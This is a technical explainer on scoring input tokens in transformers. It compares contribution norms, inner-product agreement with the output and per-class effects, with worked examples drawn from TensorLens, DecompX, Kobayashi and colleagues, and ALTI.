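# Three ways to score input tokens in transformers: size of contribution, agreement with the output, and effect on one class

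## How a prediction is divided among input tokens

Input attribution gives each part of a model's input a number for how much it mattered to the output. For a language model, the parts are tokens, the words and word fragments that text is split into before the model processes it. If a classifier labels a film review as positive, an attribution might show whether the label depends on "superb" or on the lead actor's name.

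For any given input, the vector from which a transformer computes its prediction exactly equals a sum of vectors, one per input token, plus a remainder that belongs to no particular token. This equation does not rank the tokens, because vectors have no natural order. Researchers have ranked tokens by the size of their vectors, by how well each vector agrees with the whole sum, and by how much each one raises the score of a single class. These rankings do not always match. *TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) defines all three kinds of score on one decomposition of the model, but its size score measures the matrix that produces a token's vector, not the vector itself.

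### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of D numbers that the model learned in training. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, D is 3,072. Many models add a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. The vector at a given position partway through the stack is called that position's hidden state. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes both blocks in detail.

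Attention is the only component through which one position can affect another. An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. For each position i, a head compares a "query" vector for that position with a "key" vector for every position j, and the softmax function turns the results into weights. Softmax exponentiates each number and divides by the total, so the weights a_ij are positive and add up to 1 over j. The output of the head at position i is then

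Σ_j a_ij W x_j

where x_j is the vector at position j and W is a D by D matrix that stays the same for every input. In models that generate text, j runs only over positions up to and including i.

The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix M_1, applies an activation function φ to each number in the result, and then multiplies by a second matrix M_2. The outputs of φ are the block's neurons. ReLU, the simplest activation function in common use, replaces negative numbers with zero. GELU, used in the text encoder BERT, has a similar shape but is smooth.

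Both blocks have a residual connection, which adds the block's input to its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) centres its account of the architecture on this connection. If we ignore normalization, the hidden state at any depth is the original embedding plus everything the earlier blocks have added.

Normalization keeps the numbers in a workable range. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned offset. Early transformers such as BERT apply it after each block, while newer ones apply it before. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

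The model makes its prediction from the final-layer vector at one position, which is the last token in a model that generates text or a special classification token in BERT. We write this output vector as y, taken after any last normalization the model applies before predicting. Each class k, or each token in the vocabulary, has an unembedding vector w_k, and the logit of class k is the inner product of w_k with y. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

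### Freezing the nonlinear steps

Much of this computation is linear. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a head is a linear map once its attention weights are known: the weights determine which positions contribute, and W transforms their vectors. They studied small attention-only models and ignored LayerNorm. The three nonlinear operations in a full transformer are the softmax that produces the attention weights, the division by the standard deviation in LayerNorm, and the activation function. The activation function was the hardest to handle. *Why bother with geometry?* (2023) reports that some earlier researchers left the feed-forward block out of the analysis, some replaced the activation function with a local linear approximation, and some studied only models whose activation functions had convenient properties.

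Atad and colleagues handle all three in the same way. They run the model once on the input of interest, record the value of every quantity that makes the computation nonlinear, and then treat those values as constants. The resulting computation, called the frozen linear map, is linear in the embeddings apart from bias terms.

In the attention block, the recorded quantities are the attention weights. To combine attention with the other operations, Atad and colleagues stack the L vectors of the sequence into one long vector of L × D numbers. The whole attention block then becomes a single square matrix with L × D rows:

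Att = Σ_h W_h ⊗ A_h

Here h indexes the heads, A_h is the L by L table of attention weights for head h, and ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which replaces every entry of the left matrix with that entry times the whole right matrix. The full model requires a matrix this large because attention mixes positions and the feed-forward block mixes the D dimensions within a position. A table of token-to-token weights cannot express the combination.

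In LayerNorm, subtracting the mean and multiplying by learned factors are both linear, so only the standard deviation needs to be frozen. For example, the vector (1, 5) has mean 3 and standard deviation 2. Subtracting the mean gives (−2, 2), and dividing by the standard deviation gives (−1, 1), before the learned factors are applied. The frozen version still divides by 2 when it is given a different vector.

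The activation function takes a small trick. For any number z other than zero,

φ(z) = (φ(z)/z) × z

and the ratio φ(z)/z is the quantity to record. With ReLU the ratio is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z, so freezing amounts to noting which neurons were on. With GELU it varies smoothly: about 0.84 at z = 1 and about 0.16 at z = −1. At z = 0 the ratio has no value, but these functions are zero there and any number will serve. The frozen feed-forward block, which I will write FF in the formulas, is M_1 followed by multiplication with the recorded ratios followed by M_2.

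A residual connection adds the input to the output of a block, and in matrix terms that means adding the identity matrix I. A BERT-style layer, with normalization after each block, therefore becomes

LN2 (I + FF) LN1 (I + Att)

with the rightmost factor acting first. When normalization comes before each block, the layer is (I + FF LN2)(I + Att LN1) instead. Multiplying the matrices of all layers together, later layers to the left, gives one matrix for the entire model.

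Only the rows of that matrix that belong to the output position matter for the prediction. Cutting those rows into pieces, one for each input token, leaves L blocks of size D by D. The token block T_j multiplies the embedding of token j, and the result is the contribution vector c_j = T_j x_j. The output vector is

y = Σ_j T_j x_j + b

where b collects the bias terms.

For example, in a model with one layer, one head, no normalization and no biases, the block for any token j other than the one at the output position i is T_j = a_ij (I + F) W, where F is the frozen feed-forward matrix at position i. The head scales the token's embedding by the attention weight a_ij and transforms it by W, and the result reaches the output both directly and through the feed-forward network. The block for the token at position i is (I + F)(I + a_ii W), because its embedding also passes through the residual connection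 around the head. With more layers, a token can also influence the output through other positions, and T_j is the sum over all paths from token j to the output. Every block depends on the whole input because the attention weights and the other frozen values do.

Keeping the vectors whole until the last layer matters. An older technique, attention rollout, reduces each layer to a table of token-to-token weights and multiplies the tables. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz et al., 2023) argues that this loses information at every layer, because one number cannot represent an effect with many dimensions. Two vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when a later layer adds them, but positive weights cannot capture this. DecompX instead carries the decomposed vectors through the network, and it already used the ratio φ(z)/z to pass them through the activation function.

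### The bias term

Biases are learned constants that the model adds regardless of the input, such as the offset in LayerNorm. They enter at every layer, and later layers transform them as they transform everything else. In a BERT-style layer, the biases of the components combine into

β_2 + LN2 (b_FF + (I + FF)(β_1 + LN1 b_Att))

where β_1 and β_2 are the LayerNorm offsets. (The appendix of *TensorLens* prints FF where the residual connection requires I + FF.) The simplest way to obtain b for the full model is to subtract all the contribution vectors from y.

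The bias b doesn't obviously belong to any token. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, keep it as a separate term. Modarressi and colleagues considered dropping it, but then the token contributions no longer add up to the logits, so they also devised a rule that divides each bias among the tokens. Each token's share is proportional to the absolute value of the inner product between the bias and the token's vector. Atad and colleagues leave biases out of the map when they test attribution scores and include them when they use the map to approximate the model's answers. The issue mostly disappears for Llama and several other recent model families, because their designers removed most biases from the architecture.

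### Exact, but not unique

The equation for y holds exactly at the input that supplied the frozen values. Each step replaced a quantity with its own value, so the frozen model and the original perform the same arithmetic. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) checked this numerically on open models with up to 70 billion parameters. For the plotted sizes of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, the sum of the token contributions reproduced the output vector with a relative error of about one in a million in 32-bit arithmetic. A workshop version of the work, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reports errors below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic, so only rounding error remains. The frozen values would be different for another input, and this check does not show whether the map predicts how the output changes when the input does.

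More than one way of dividing the output is exact, however. Suppose a GELU neuron receives 1.5 from token P and −0.5 from token Q, so its input is 1 and its output is 0.84. The ratio rule multiplies both parts by 0.84. Oh and Schuler use the tangent to the GELU curve at z = 1. This line has slope 1.08 and does not pass through the origin, so they multiply both parts by 1.08 and assign the intercept to the bias term. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) holds the neuron's output fixed and divides it among the tokens using a softmax over what each token supplied.

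| Rule | Token P | Token Q | Bias term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio (Atad and colleagues; Modarressi and colleagues) | 1.26 | −0.42 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Tangent (Oh and Schuler) | 1.62 | −0.54 | −0.24 | 0.84 |
| Softmax shares (Hong and colleagues) | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.84 |

Under all three rules, the tokens' parts add up to the correct total. But token Q, which lowered the neuron's input, receives a negative part of the output under the first two rules and a positive part under the third. The softmax rule also doesn't give each token a fixed matrix, because each token's share depends on what the other tokens contributed.

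Newer models require a further choice about which part of a neuron to freeze. Llama's feed-forward block uses SwiGLU, in which each neuron is the product of a gate, which has passed through an activation function, and a plain linear term, both of which depend on the input. Golden freezes the gate and divides the neuron's output according to each token's contribution to the linear term. Freezing the linear term and applying the ratio rule to the gate would give the same output but divide it differently.

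I can find no argument in this literature that one of these rules is the correct one.

Atad and colleagues list the ratio as a limitation and say they chose it for simplicity, while Modarressi and colleagues defend it for its completeness and efficiency. Any score computed from the contribution vectors depends on this choice.

### Computing the map

Atad and colleagues compute the frozen linear map without multiplying the enormous matrices. They patch the model so that it uses the stored attention weights, activation ratios and LayerNorm scales instead of computing new ones. They then use standard gradient software to compute the Jacobian, the table of partial derivatives of every output number with respect to every input number. The Jacobian of a linear function is that function's matrix, so the result is the frozen linear map.

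Multiplying the Jacobian of the unpatched model by the embeddings does not give back y, because that Jacobian also includes the effect of small input changes on the attention weights and the other frozen quantities. Golden ran both versions, and only the patched one reconstructed the output. Current work on circuit tracing, which follows the influence of internal features through a network, uses the same technique. For example, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) treats normalization, attention and the feed-forward nonlinearities as constants when it computes the influence of one feature on another.

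Computing the map for only one output position takes much less memory. For a text of 128 tokens and D = 768, the size of BERT-Base, the full map has about 9.7 billion entries, while the part for one position has about 75 million. Even so, memory limited the experiments of Atad and colleagues to models of at most a billion parameters and texts of moderate length. Golden reports around 10 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B on an input of eight tokens. Someone who needs only the contribution vectors can skip the blocks and carry one vector per token through the layers, as Oh and Schuler do.

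### A worked example

An example with two hidden dimensions, three tokens and no biases is small enough to check by hand. The entries in its token blocks were chosen to keep the arithmetic short and do not come from a trained model.

| Token | Embedding x_j | Token block T_j | Contribution vector c_j |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (4, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | rows (2, 0) and (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
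| C | (1, 1) | rows (3, −2) and (−2, 1) | (1, −1) |

The block for A is the identity, so it leaves A's embedding unchanged, and the block for B doubles B's embedding. The contribution vector for C has first entry 3 × 1 − 2 × 1 = 1 and second entry −2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = −1. The three contribution vectors add up to the output vector y = (5, 1).

Suppose there are two classes, with unembedding vectors w_1 = (1, 1) and w_2 = (1, −1). The logit is 5 + 1 = 6 for class 1 and 5 − 1 = 4 for class 2. Softmax gives class 1 a probability of 0.881, so the model predicts class 1.

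Token A supplied most of the first coordinate of y and none of the second. Token B contributed only to the second coordinate, and token C added a little to the first and subtracted from the second. To say which token mattered most, we have to choose a way to turn each contribution vector into a single number.

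## Scoring a token by the size of its contribution

The simplest number to take from a contribution vector is its length, or Euclidean norm ‖c_j‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the worked example, the norms are 4 for token A, 2 for token B and 1.41 for token C, so a norm-based score ranks them in that order.

The best argument for scoring by length is that y is a sum, so a vector close to zero can't change it much, whatever its direction. Subtracting c_j from y, with everything else left alone, moves y by exactly ‖c_j‖ and changes the logit of class k by at most ‖w_k‖ × ‖c_j‖. A vector with a tiny norm therefore contributes little to every logit, and nobody has to choose a target class to compute the score. This is useful in the middle of a network, where hidden states have no classes attached to them, and in models that produce vectors for search, which have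 no classes at all. The score also takes little compute, because it needs only a forward pass and no gradients.

### Correcting attention weights

A common way to find out which tokens a transformer was using was to plot the attention weights a_ij and look for large ones. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a token's contribution to a head's output also depends on the vector being weighted. The output is Σ_j a_ij f(x_j), where f(x_j) is the vector at position j after the head has multiplied it by a matrix W and added a bias. Suppose a head gives a comma a weight of 0.8 and a noun a weight of 0.2, but f(x_j) has length 0.5 for the comma and 5 for the noun. The comma then adds a vector of length 0.4 and the noun a vector of length 1, so the noun contributes more despite its smaller weight. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed scoring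 each token by ‖a_ij f(x_j)‖, the length of the vector it adds, instead of by a_ij.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested how much difference this makes in BERT-base, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the length of f(x_j) typically varied by about 22% around its mean. This variation matters more than its size suggests because, for some tokens, length was closely related to weight. BERT's input contains a separator token after each segment of text, and Clark and colleagues had already found that many heads give it a very large weight. Kobayashi and colleagues found that its transformed vectors are short, and tend to be shortest where the weights are largest. The Spearman correlation between weight and length, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.69 for the separator. It was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas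 and periods, and only −0.06 for all other tokens.

So the tokens with the largest attention weights contributed rather little. This fits another of Clark and colleagues' results, that changing the attention weights on the separator hardly affects BERT's predictions of masked words. They had guessed that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing to add. This could work because a head's weights must add up to 1, and weight on the separator's near-zero vector contributes almost nothing.

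Rarer words also had longer transformed vectors (a correlation of 0.75 between length and frequency rank), while the attention weights had almost no correlation with frequency rank (0.06).

Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer to translate German into English and used its attention to guess which German word corresponds to each English one. For every English word, they picked the German word with either the largest weight or the largest norm. They scored these guesses by alignment error rate, which is 0 for a perfect match with the human annotation. In the best layer, choosing by norm instead of weight reduced the error from 29.8 to 25.0, averaged over five training runs. Two programs built specifically for word alignment, fast_align and GIZA++, scored 28.4 and 21.0. Much of the improvement came from the end-of-sentence token, which received large weights but had short vectors,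 like the separator in BERT.

These figures pair each German word with the English word the model has just received. When the researchers instead used the English word the model was about to produce, the best layer did worse under both scores, with errors of 47.7 for weights and 41.4 for norms. The layer with the largest average norms was the most accurate for incoming words, but its error for outgoing words was 83.0. Kobayashi and colleagues did not explain this contrast. One likely reason is that this layer is an early one, and they had observed that early layers attend to the counterpart of the incoming word. If that is right, the largest vectors in this model reflect the word it has just read and carry little information about the word it is choosing.

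### Adding the rest of the layer

A head's output is only part of what reaches the next layer. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extends the decomposition to the residual connection and the LayerNorm around attention. It treats LayerNorm as a frozen linear map. At each position, it measures the length of the part that came from the position's own vector and the length of the part that came from all other positions together. The context-mixing ratio is the second length divided by the sum of the two.

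| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Norms of the attention output | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with the residual connection assumed to count for half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Norms, with the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Norms, with the residual connection and LayerNorm | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Attention rollout, the older technique that multiplies tables of weights, assumes the half-and-half split in the third row. The measured ratio is far lower, because the residual connection carries a much longer vector than the one attention adds. LayerNorm's learned factors then shrink attention's part slightly more. The ratio also falls with model size, from 37% in BERT-tiny to 15% in BERT-large. The low ratio may explain why other researchers could replace the learned attention patterns of many heads with uniform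 ones and lose almost no accuracy.

Context may still matter substantially to the final output. If each of 12 layers kept 81.2% of a position's own vector, a rough estimate that multiplies these shares across layers, as rollout does, would leave only about 8% on the path that never passes through another position.

The analysis still left out the feed-forward block, which processes each position separately and so can't bring in new tokens. But the block's input already mixes vectors from several tokens, and its nonlinear function can enlarge one token's part of the mixture relative to another's. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) used integrated gradients to divide the block's output among those vectors. This method follows a straight path from a baseline input to the real one and credits each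 input with its average gradient along the path, multiplied by its change from the baseline.

For a single neuron with a baseline of zero, the exact division used by Kobayashi and colleagues gives the same result as DecompX, which they describe as using a coarse linear approximation. The neuron's input is a sum z = Σ_j z_j, and the average slope of the activation function φ between 0 and z is φ(z)/z. Token j therefore receives z_j × φ(z)/z, which is the ratio rule that DecompX and *TensorLens* use. This derives the ratio rule from an established attribution method, but the derivation depends on choosing zero as the baseline.

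With this tool, Kobayashi and colleagues studied eleven models of the BERT family, GPT-2 and a small model called OPT. They ranked all pairs of tokens by norm before and after each component and recorded how much the ranking changed, on a scale where 0 means no change. The feed-forward network alone changed the ranking by 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2, averaged over layers. The network strengthened links between fragments of the same word and between words that form a name or a fixed expression. For example, when the input was "Tokyo is the capital of" followed by a masked word, the network in BERT's last layer strengthened the contribution of "Tokyo" to the masked position.

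The next two steps undid most of this change. In most layers the residual connection's vector, which bypasses the feed-forward network, was more than twice as long as the network's output, so adding it moved the ranking back towards its earlier state. The next LayerNorm moved it back further, because its learned factors tend to be small in the few hidden dimensions where the feed-forward output is extreme. When Kobayashi and colleagues left out the 1% of dimensions with the smallest factors, the change due to the feed-forward network fell by more than half in BERT, to 0.09, and nearly to zero in GPT-2, to 0.02.

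This cancellation happens between components of a layer, not between tokens, but it still affects the score. A norm taken right after the feed-forward network would include, for some tokens, content that the following steps largely remove. Contribution vectors carried to the end of the model avoid this error because every later component has already acted on them.

### Comparing norms with gradients

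The same problem shows up in an earlier attempt to score input tokens for a whole model. In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) computed a table of norms for each layer and multiplied the tables together, as rollout does, to get one score per input token for the final vector at the classification position. They fine-tuned BERT-base on three tasks: the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and hate speech (HateXplain). For each text, they compared the ranking of the tokens by these scores with a ranking by gradient saliency. To compute a token's saliency, they took the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to the token's embedding, multiplied it entry by entry with the embedding, and took the norm of the result.

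| Score combined across layers | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Norms of the attention output | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| With the first residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| With the first LayerNorm as well | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| With both LayerNorms (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The entries are average Spearman correlations with saliency. Attention weights are almost uncorrelated with saliency on SST-2 and MNLI, while norms are correlated with it, and including the residual connection raises the correlation considerably. The correlation drops sharply when the calculation includes only one of the two LayerNorms. Modarressi and colleagues found that the extreme learned factors in the first LayerNorm run opposite to those in the second. They suspect that the two LayerNorms partly cancel each other, so that a norm taken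 between them is badly distorted. GlobEnc still leaves out the direct effect of the feed-forward network, which DecompX later included.

Norms were also much faster to compute. For 256 film reviews, the gradient-based contributions between all pairs of positions took about two hours on one graphics card, while all the weight-based and norm-based tables together took five seconds.

The correlations are good evidence only to the extent that saliency is a good standard, which is open to dispute. Saliency measures how the class score responds to very small changes in the embedding, including their effect through the attention weights, which differs from a token's share of the output. Kobayashi and colleagues had already objected in 2020 to scores that use only the norm of a gradient, because these don't depend on the size of the input. Modarressi and colleagues avoid that objection by multiplying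 the gradient by the embedding, but a high correlation still shows only that the two scores agree.

Saliency and the contribution norm could also agree and both be wrong. If we treat the frozen linear map of the worked example as the whole model, the saliency of the tokens for class 1 is 4 for A, 2 for B and 1.41 for C, exactly the norms of their contribution vectors. Yet token C adds nothing to the logit of class 1, because its contribution vector (1, −1) has an inner product of zero with w_1 = (1, 1). The entry-by-entry product for C is also (1, −1). Adding its two entries would give the correct answer of 0, but taking the norm gives 1.41. Saliency in this form discards signs just as the contribution norm does, so comparing the two can't show what either loses by discarding them.

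### Measuring the matrix instead of the vector

In *TensorLens*, Atad and colleagues also define a norm-based score, but they take the norm of the token block T_j without the embedding x_j. Their score is ‖T_j‖, whereas the score of Kobayashi and colleagues, extended to the whole model, would be ‖T_j x_j‖.

A matrix has more than one norm. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of all its entries, as if the matrix were one long vector. In the definition of their score, Atad and colleagues write the norm with a subscript 2 and don't say which norm they mean. Their appendix uses the same symbol for the spectral norm of the whole map, which suggests that they use the spectral norm for the blocks too.

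In the worked example the choice makes no difference to the ranking:

| Token | Norm of x_j | Norm of c_j | Spectral norm of T_j | Frobenius norm of T_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1.41 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| C | 1.41 | 1.41 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The norm of the contribution vector gives the order A, B, C, and either norm of the token block gives the reverse order.

Token A has the largest contribution because its embedding is long, even though its block only copies the embedding. Token C has the largest block, but its embedding, (1, 1), lies close to the direction that the block shrinks. The block shrinks vectors to 0.24 of their length along that direction and stretches them to 4.24 times their length along the perpendicular one. In general, ‖c_j‖ is at most the spectral norm of T_j times ‖x_j‖. For C this upper limit is about 6, while ‖c_j‖ is 1.41.

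The spectral and Frobenius norms can also rank blocks differently. A block that multiplies one coordinate by 3 and deletes the other has a value of 3 under both norms. A block that multiplies both coordinates by 2.5 has a spectral norm of 2.5 but a Frobenius norm of 3.54. The Frobenius norm is higher than the spectral norm when a block passes on many directions moderately well, and with hundreds of hidden dimensions the difference could be large.

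The 2020 objection to gradient norms applies to both versions. If b is a sum of terms of the form k × a, the gradient with respect to each a is its k, whatever the value of a. Kobayashi and colleagues compared using this gradient to reading an attention weight without looking at the vector it multiplies, though they cautioned that real attention isn't linear like their example. The frozen map is linear apart from its bias terms, and its Jacobian with respect to x_j is T_j, so the comparison holds here without that caution.

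The block norm measures how strongly the frozen model would pass on a vector placed at position j, not the size of what the token contributed. This is a property of the route between two positions and is closer to what an attention weight describes, so the norm is still reasonable for generalizing attention matrices, as Atad and colleagues set out to do.

How often the two rankings differ in trained models is unknown. Atad and colleagues found that the block norm beats older attention-based scores in removal tests on BERT, but they do not report results for ‖T_j x_j‖. The omitted lengths may not matter much in BERT, since LayerNorm keeps them similar. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors entering BERT's layers typically vary in length by only about 12% around their mean. But even when lengths are similar, direction still affects the contribution, which is why token C ranks last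 by contribution and first by block norm.

### What a length leaves out

Reversing the sign of every entry in a contribution vector doesn't change its norm, so the norm can't distinguish support from opposition. If one word in a review moves y towards "positive" and another moves it equally far towards "negative", the two words get the same score.

The lengths of the contributions also don't add up to the length of their total. In the worked example, the three norms sum to 7.41, but y = (5, 1) has a norm of 5.10. The sum 7.41 doesn't correspond to anything the model computed, so dividing token A's norm of 4 by it doesn't show that A accounts for 54% of the output.

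Because norms don't add up, scoring a word is harder when a tokenizer splits it into fragments. Suppose a word's two fragments contribute (3, 0) and (−3, 1). Their norms are 3 and 3.16, but the whole word contributes (0, 1), with a norm of 1. The vectors should be added before taking the norm. In their alignment experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues instead added the norms of a German word's fragments. This can overstate the norm of the word's combined vector but never understate it, so the procedure may favour words that the tokenizer splits.

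Bias terms raise a similar difficulty. The 2020 score includes the head's bias in f(x_j), so each token receives a share of the bias proportional to its attention weight. The 2023 study moves that bias into a separate term. Both conventions give the same total, but including or excluding the bias changes the length of each token's contribution and may change the ranking.

Two large contributions can also cancel each other. If three tokens contribute (10, 0), (−9, 0) and (0, 3), the output is (1, 3). The first two tokens rank highest by length, but together they supply only (1, 0), which is shorter than the third token's contribution. Each of the first two does matter in the sense that removing its vector would change the output a great deal. But the ranking is misleading as a list of where the output came from, because it puts the third token last even though that token supplies most of the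 output.

None of the norm-based studies described here measures how often contributions from different tokens cancel in trained models. One could measure this by dividing ‖y‖, excluding the bias term, by the sum of the contribution norms. The ratio is 1 when all the vectors point the same way and approaches 0 when they cancel completely. It is 0.69 in the worked example and 0.14 in the example with three tokens. The context-mixing ratio of Kobayashi and colleagues doesn't show how much the vectors cancel, because it adds up the vectors from all other positions before taking the length. A value of 18.8% could mean that other tokens each contribute little, or that they contribute a lot and partly cancel.

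Even without cancellation, a large contribution may have no effect on the choice between classes. Token A has the longest contribution vector in the worked example, (4, 0). With w_1 = (1, 1) and w_2 = (1, −1), it adds 4 to the logit of each class. Softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so subtracting (4, 0) from y leaves the probability of class 1 at 0.881.

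## Scoring a token by its agreement with the output vector

A contribution vector has the same length whether it survives into the output or other tokens cancel it. To tell these cases apart, a score has to compare each contribution with the whole output vector y. The inner-product score of token j does this with the number

y · c_j = yᵀ T_j x_j

Atad and colleagues call this the input-output score because it multiplies the token block by the input embedding on one side and the output vector on the other.

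The inner product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. A contribution at a right angle to y therefore scores zero, however long it is, and a contribution that points away from y gets a negative score. Since ‖y‖ is the same for every token in a text, the score ranks tokens by how far their contributions extend in the direction of y.

If there are no biases, y is the sum of the contributions. Each contribution has a part along y and a part at a right angle to it. The parts at a right angle must add up to zero, because y has no component at a right angle to itself, so y is the sum of the parts along it. The inner product measures these parts, which is the case for ranking tokens by it. Like the norm, this score doesn't require a target class.

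In the worked example, where y = (5, 1), the scores are:

| Token | Contribution c_j | Norm of c_j | Cosine with y | Inner-product score | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 4 | 0.98 | 20 | 77% |
| B | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.20 | 2 | 8% |
| C | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 0.55 | 4 | 15% |

Token C now ranks above B, although C's contribution is smaller. Most of B's vector is perpendicular to the output vector, while C adds to the output's large first coordinate.

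### What the scores add up to

To find the total, take the inner product of y with both sides of the equation y = Σ_j c_j + b:

‖y‖² = Σ_j y · c_j + y · b

The scores of all tokens therefore add up to the squared length of y minus the inner product of y with the bias term. In the worked example, which has no biases, the scores add up to 20 + 2 + 4 = 26, which equals the squared length of y, 5² + 1².

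This total makes it meaningful to speak of a token's share, which norms do not allow. When a tokenizer splits a word into fragments, adding the fragments' scores also gives the same result as scoring the whole word, because the inner product of y with a sum of vectors equals the sum of the inner products.

The inner product also reflects cancellation between tokens. If three tokens contribute (10, 0), (−9, 0) and (0, 3), the output is (1, 3), and their inner products with it are 10, −9 and 9. The third token ranks last by norm but just behind the first by inner product, and the second token's negative score shows that it is opposed to the output.

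The first token still comes out on top, even though the second cancels nine tenths of its contribution. The reason is that y contains c_j itself, so each score has two parts:

y · c_j = ‖c_j‖² + c_j · (y − c_j)

The first part is the squared length of the token's contribution, and the second is that contribution's agreement with the rest of the sum. For the first token, these are 100 and −90. A long contribution has a large positive first part, so its score is negative only if the second part is negative enough to outweigh it.

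The score divides ‖y‖² fairly among the tokens, if ‖y‖² is the right quantity to divide. For every pair of tokens j and k, the squared length contains the term c_j · c_k twice, and each token's score includes one copy. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it, gives the same division when the value of any group of tokens is the squared length of their summed contributions.

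The score also takes little compute. One backward pass through the patched model, starting from y, yields yᵀ T_j for every token. An inner product with each token's embedding then gives all the scores, without computing any D by D block.

### Agreement with the bias

Atad and colleagues leave out biases when they derive the sum, so in their version the scores add up to ‖y‖². But if y is the hidden state that the model actually computed, it still includes the biases. Each token's score then includes b · c_j, its agreement with the bias vector b, which does not come from any token.

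A bias term can reorder the tokens. Suppose the worked example had a bias term b = (−4, 3). The output would be (1, 4) instead of (5, 1), and the scores of A, B and C would be 4, 8 and −3. Token B would move from last place to first, although all three contributions are unchanged. The scores would sum to 9, which is the output's squared length, 17, minus the bias term's score, 8.

In BERT the bias term is far from small. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, measured it with an early relative of the inner-product score. They divided BERT's output vector by component, not by input token, into four vectors: one from the embedding at the same position, one from all the attention blocks, one from all the feed-forward blocks, and one from the biases. They wanted a measure that depends both on a part's direction and on its relative size, and chose

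(y · t) / ‖y‖²

where t is one of the four vectors. The four shares add up to 1. On 10,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, the biases accounted for up to 23% of BERT-base's final output, and the embedding for 4.5%. The attention share never averaged above 30% in any layer, which leaves at least 42% of the final output for the feed-forward blocks. In two versions of BERT that other developers had fine-tuned, one to recognize names and one to answer questions, the biases had a much smaller share.

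Mickus and colleagues also tested which of the four vectors BERT needs to predict masked words. They passed each vector, and each combination of them, through BERT's own unembedding.

| Vectors used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward only | 1.4% |
| Biases only | 4.4% |
| Attention only | 39.6% |
| Attention and feed-forward | 22.2% |
| Feed-forward and biases | 48.8% |
| All four | 57.3% |

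The feed-forward part has the largest share but predicts almost nothing by itself, and adding it to the attention part makes the predictions worse unless the biases are also included. It does contain useful information, since a new classifier trained on it alone reached 53.8%, but BERT's unembedding can't use that information without the biases. A component's share of y's length therefore doesn't show how much it contributes to the prediction. The same could be true of tokens, because the formula is the same.

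### Distance to the output as an alternative

Another way to measure agreement is to ask how close a contribution comes to the output. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, built a method called ALTI on this idea. It works layer by layer. For each position, it divides the output of the attention block, including the residual connection and LayerNorm, into one vector per token. If y and c_j now stand for that output and its parts, token j's share is

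max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − c_j‖₁) / Σ_k max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − c_k‖₁)

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, so ‖y − c_j‖₁ is the Manhattan distance between the contribution c_j and the output y. A contribution equal to y gets the highest possible value, and one whose distance from y is greater than ‖y‖₁ gets zero. ALTI then multiplies the tables of shares from all layers, as attention rollout does.

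Ferrando and colleagues gave two reasons for using distance instead of the norm that Kobayashi and colleagues had used. First, the norm ignores direction. The vectors that make up an attention block's output point in many directions, especially in early layers, although the outputs themselves point in similar directions, with average cosines close to 1 for randomly chosen tokens. Second, a few hidden dimensions have very large values. These dominate the Euclidean norm because it squares every entry. The Manhattan distance reduces their influence by adding absolute values instead.

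They tested the two reasons separately by deleting the highest-ranked tokens and recording how far the probability of the predicted class fell. For BERT on the SST-2 film reviews, the average fall was 0.134 with norms and 0.300 with Euclidean distance, so taking direction into account more than doubled it. Manhattan distance raised it slightly, to 0.317. For RoBERTa the three figures were 0.168, 0.230 and 0.269, so the choice of distance mattered more than for BERT. These results compare tables that rollout multiplies together, so they don't directly show that agreement is a better score than length for contributions carried through the whole model.

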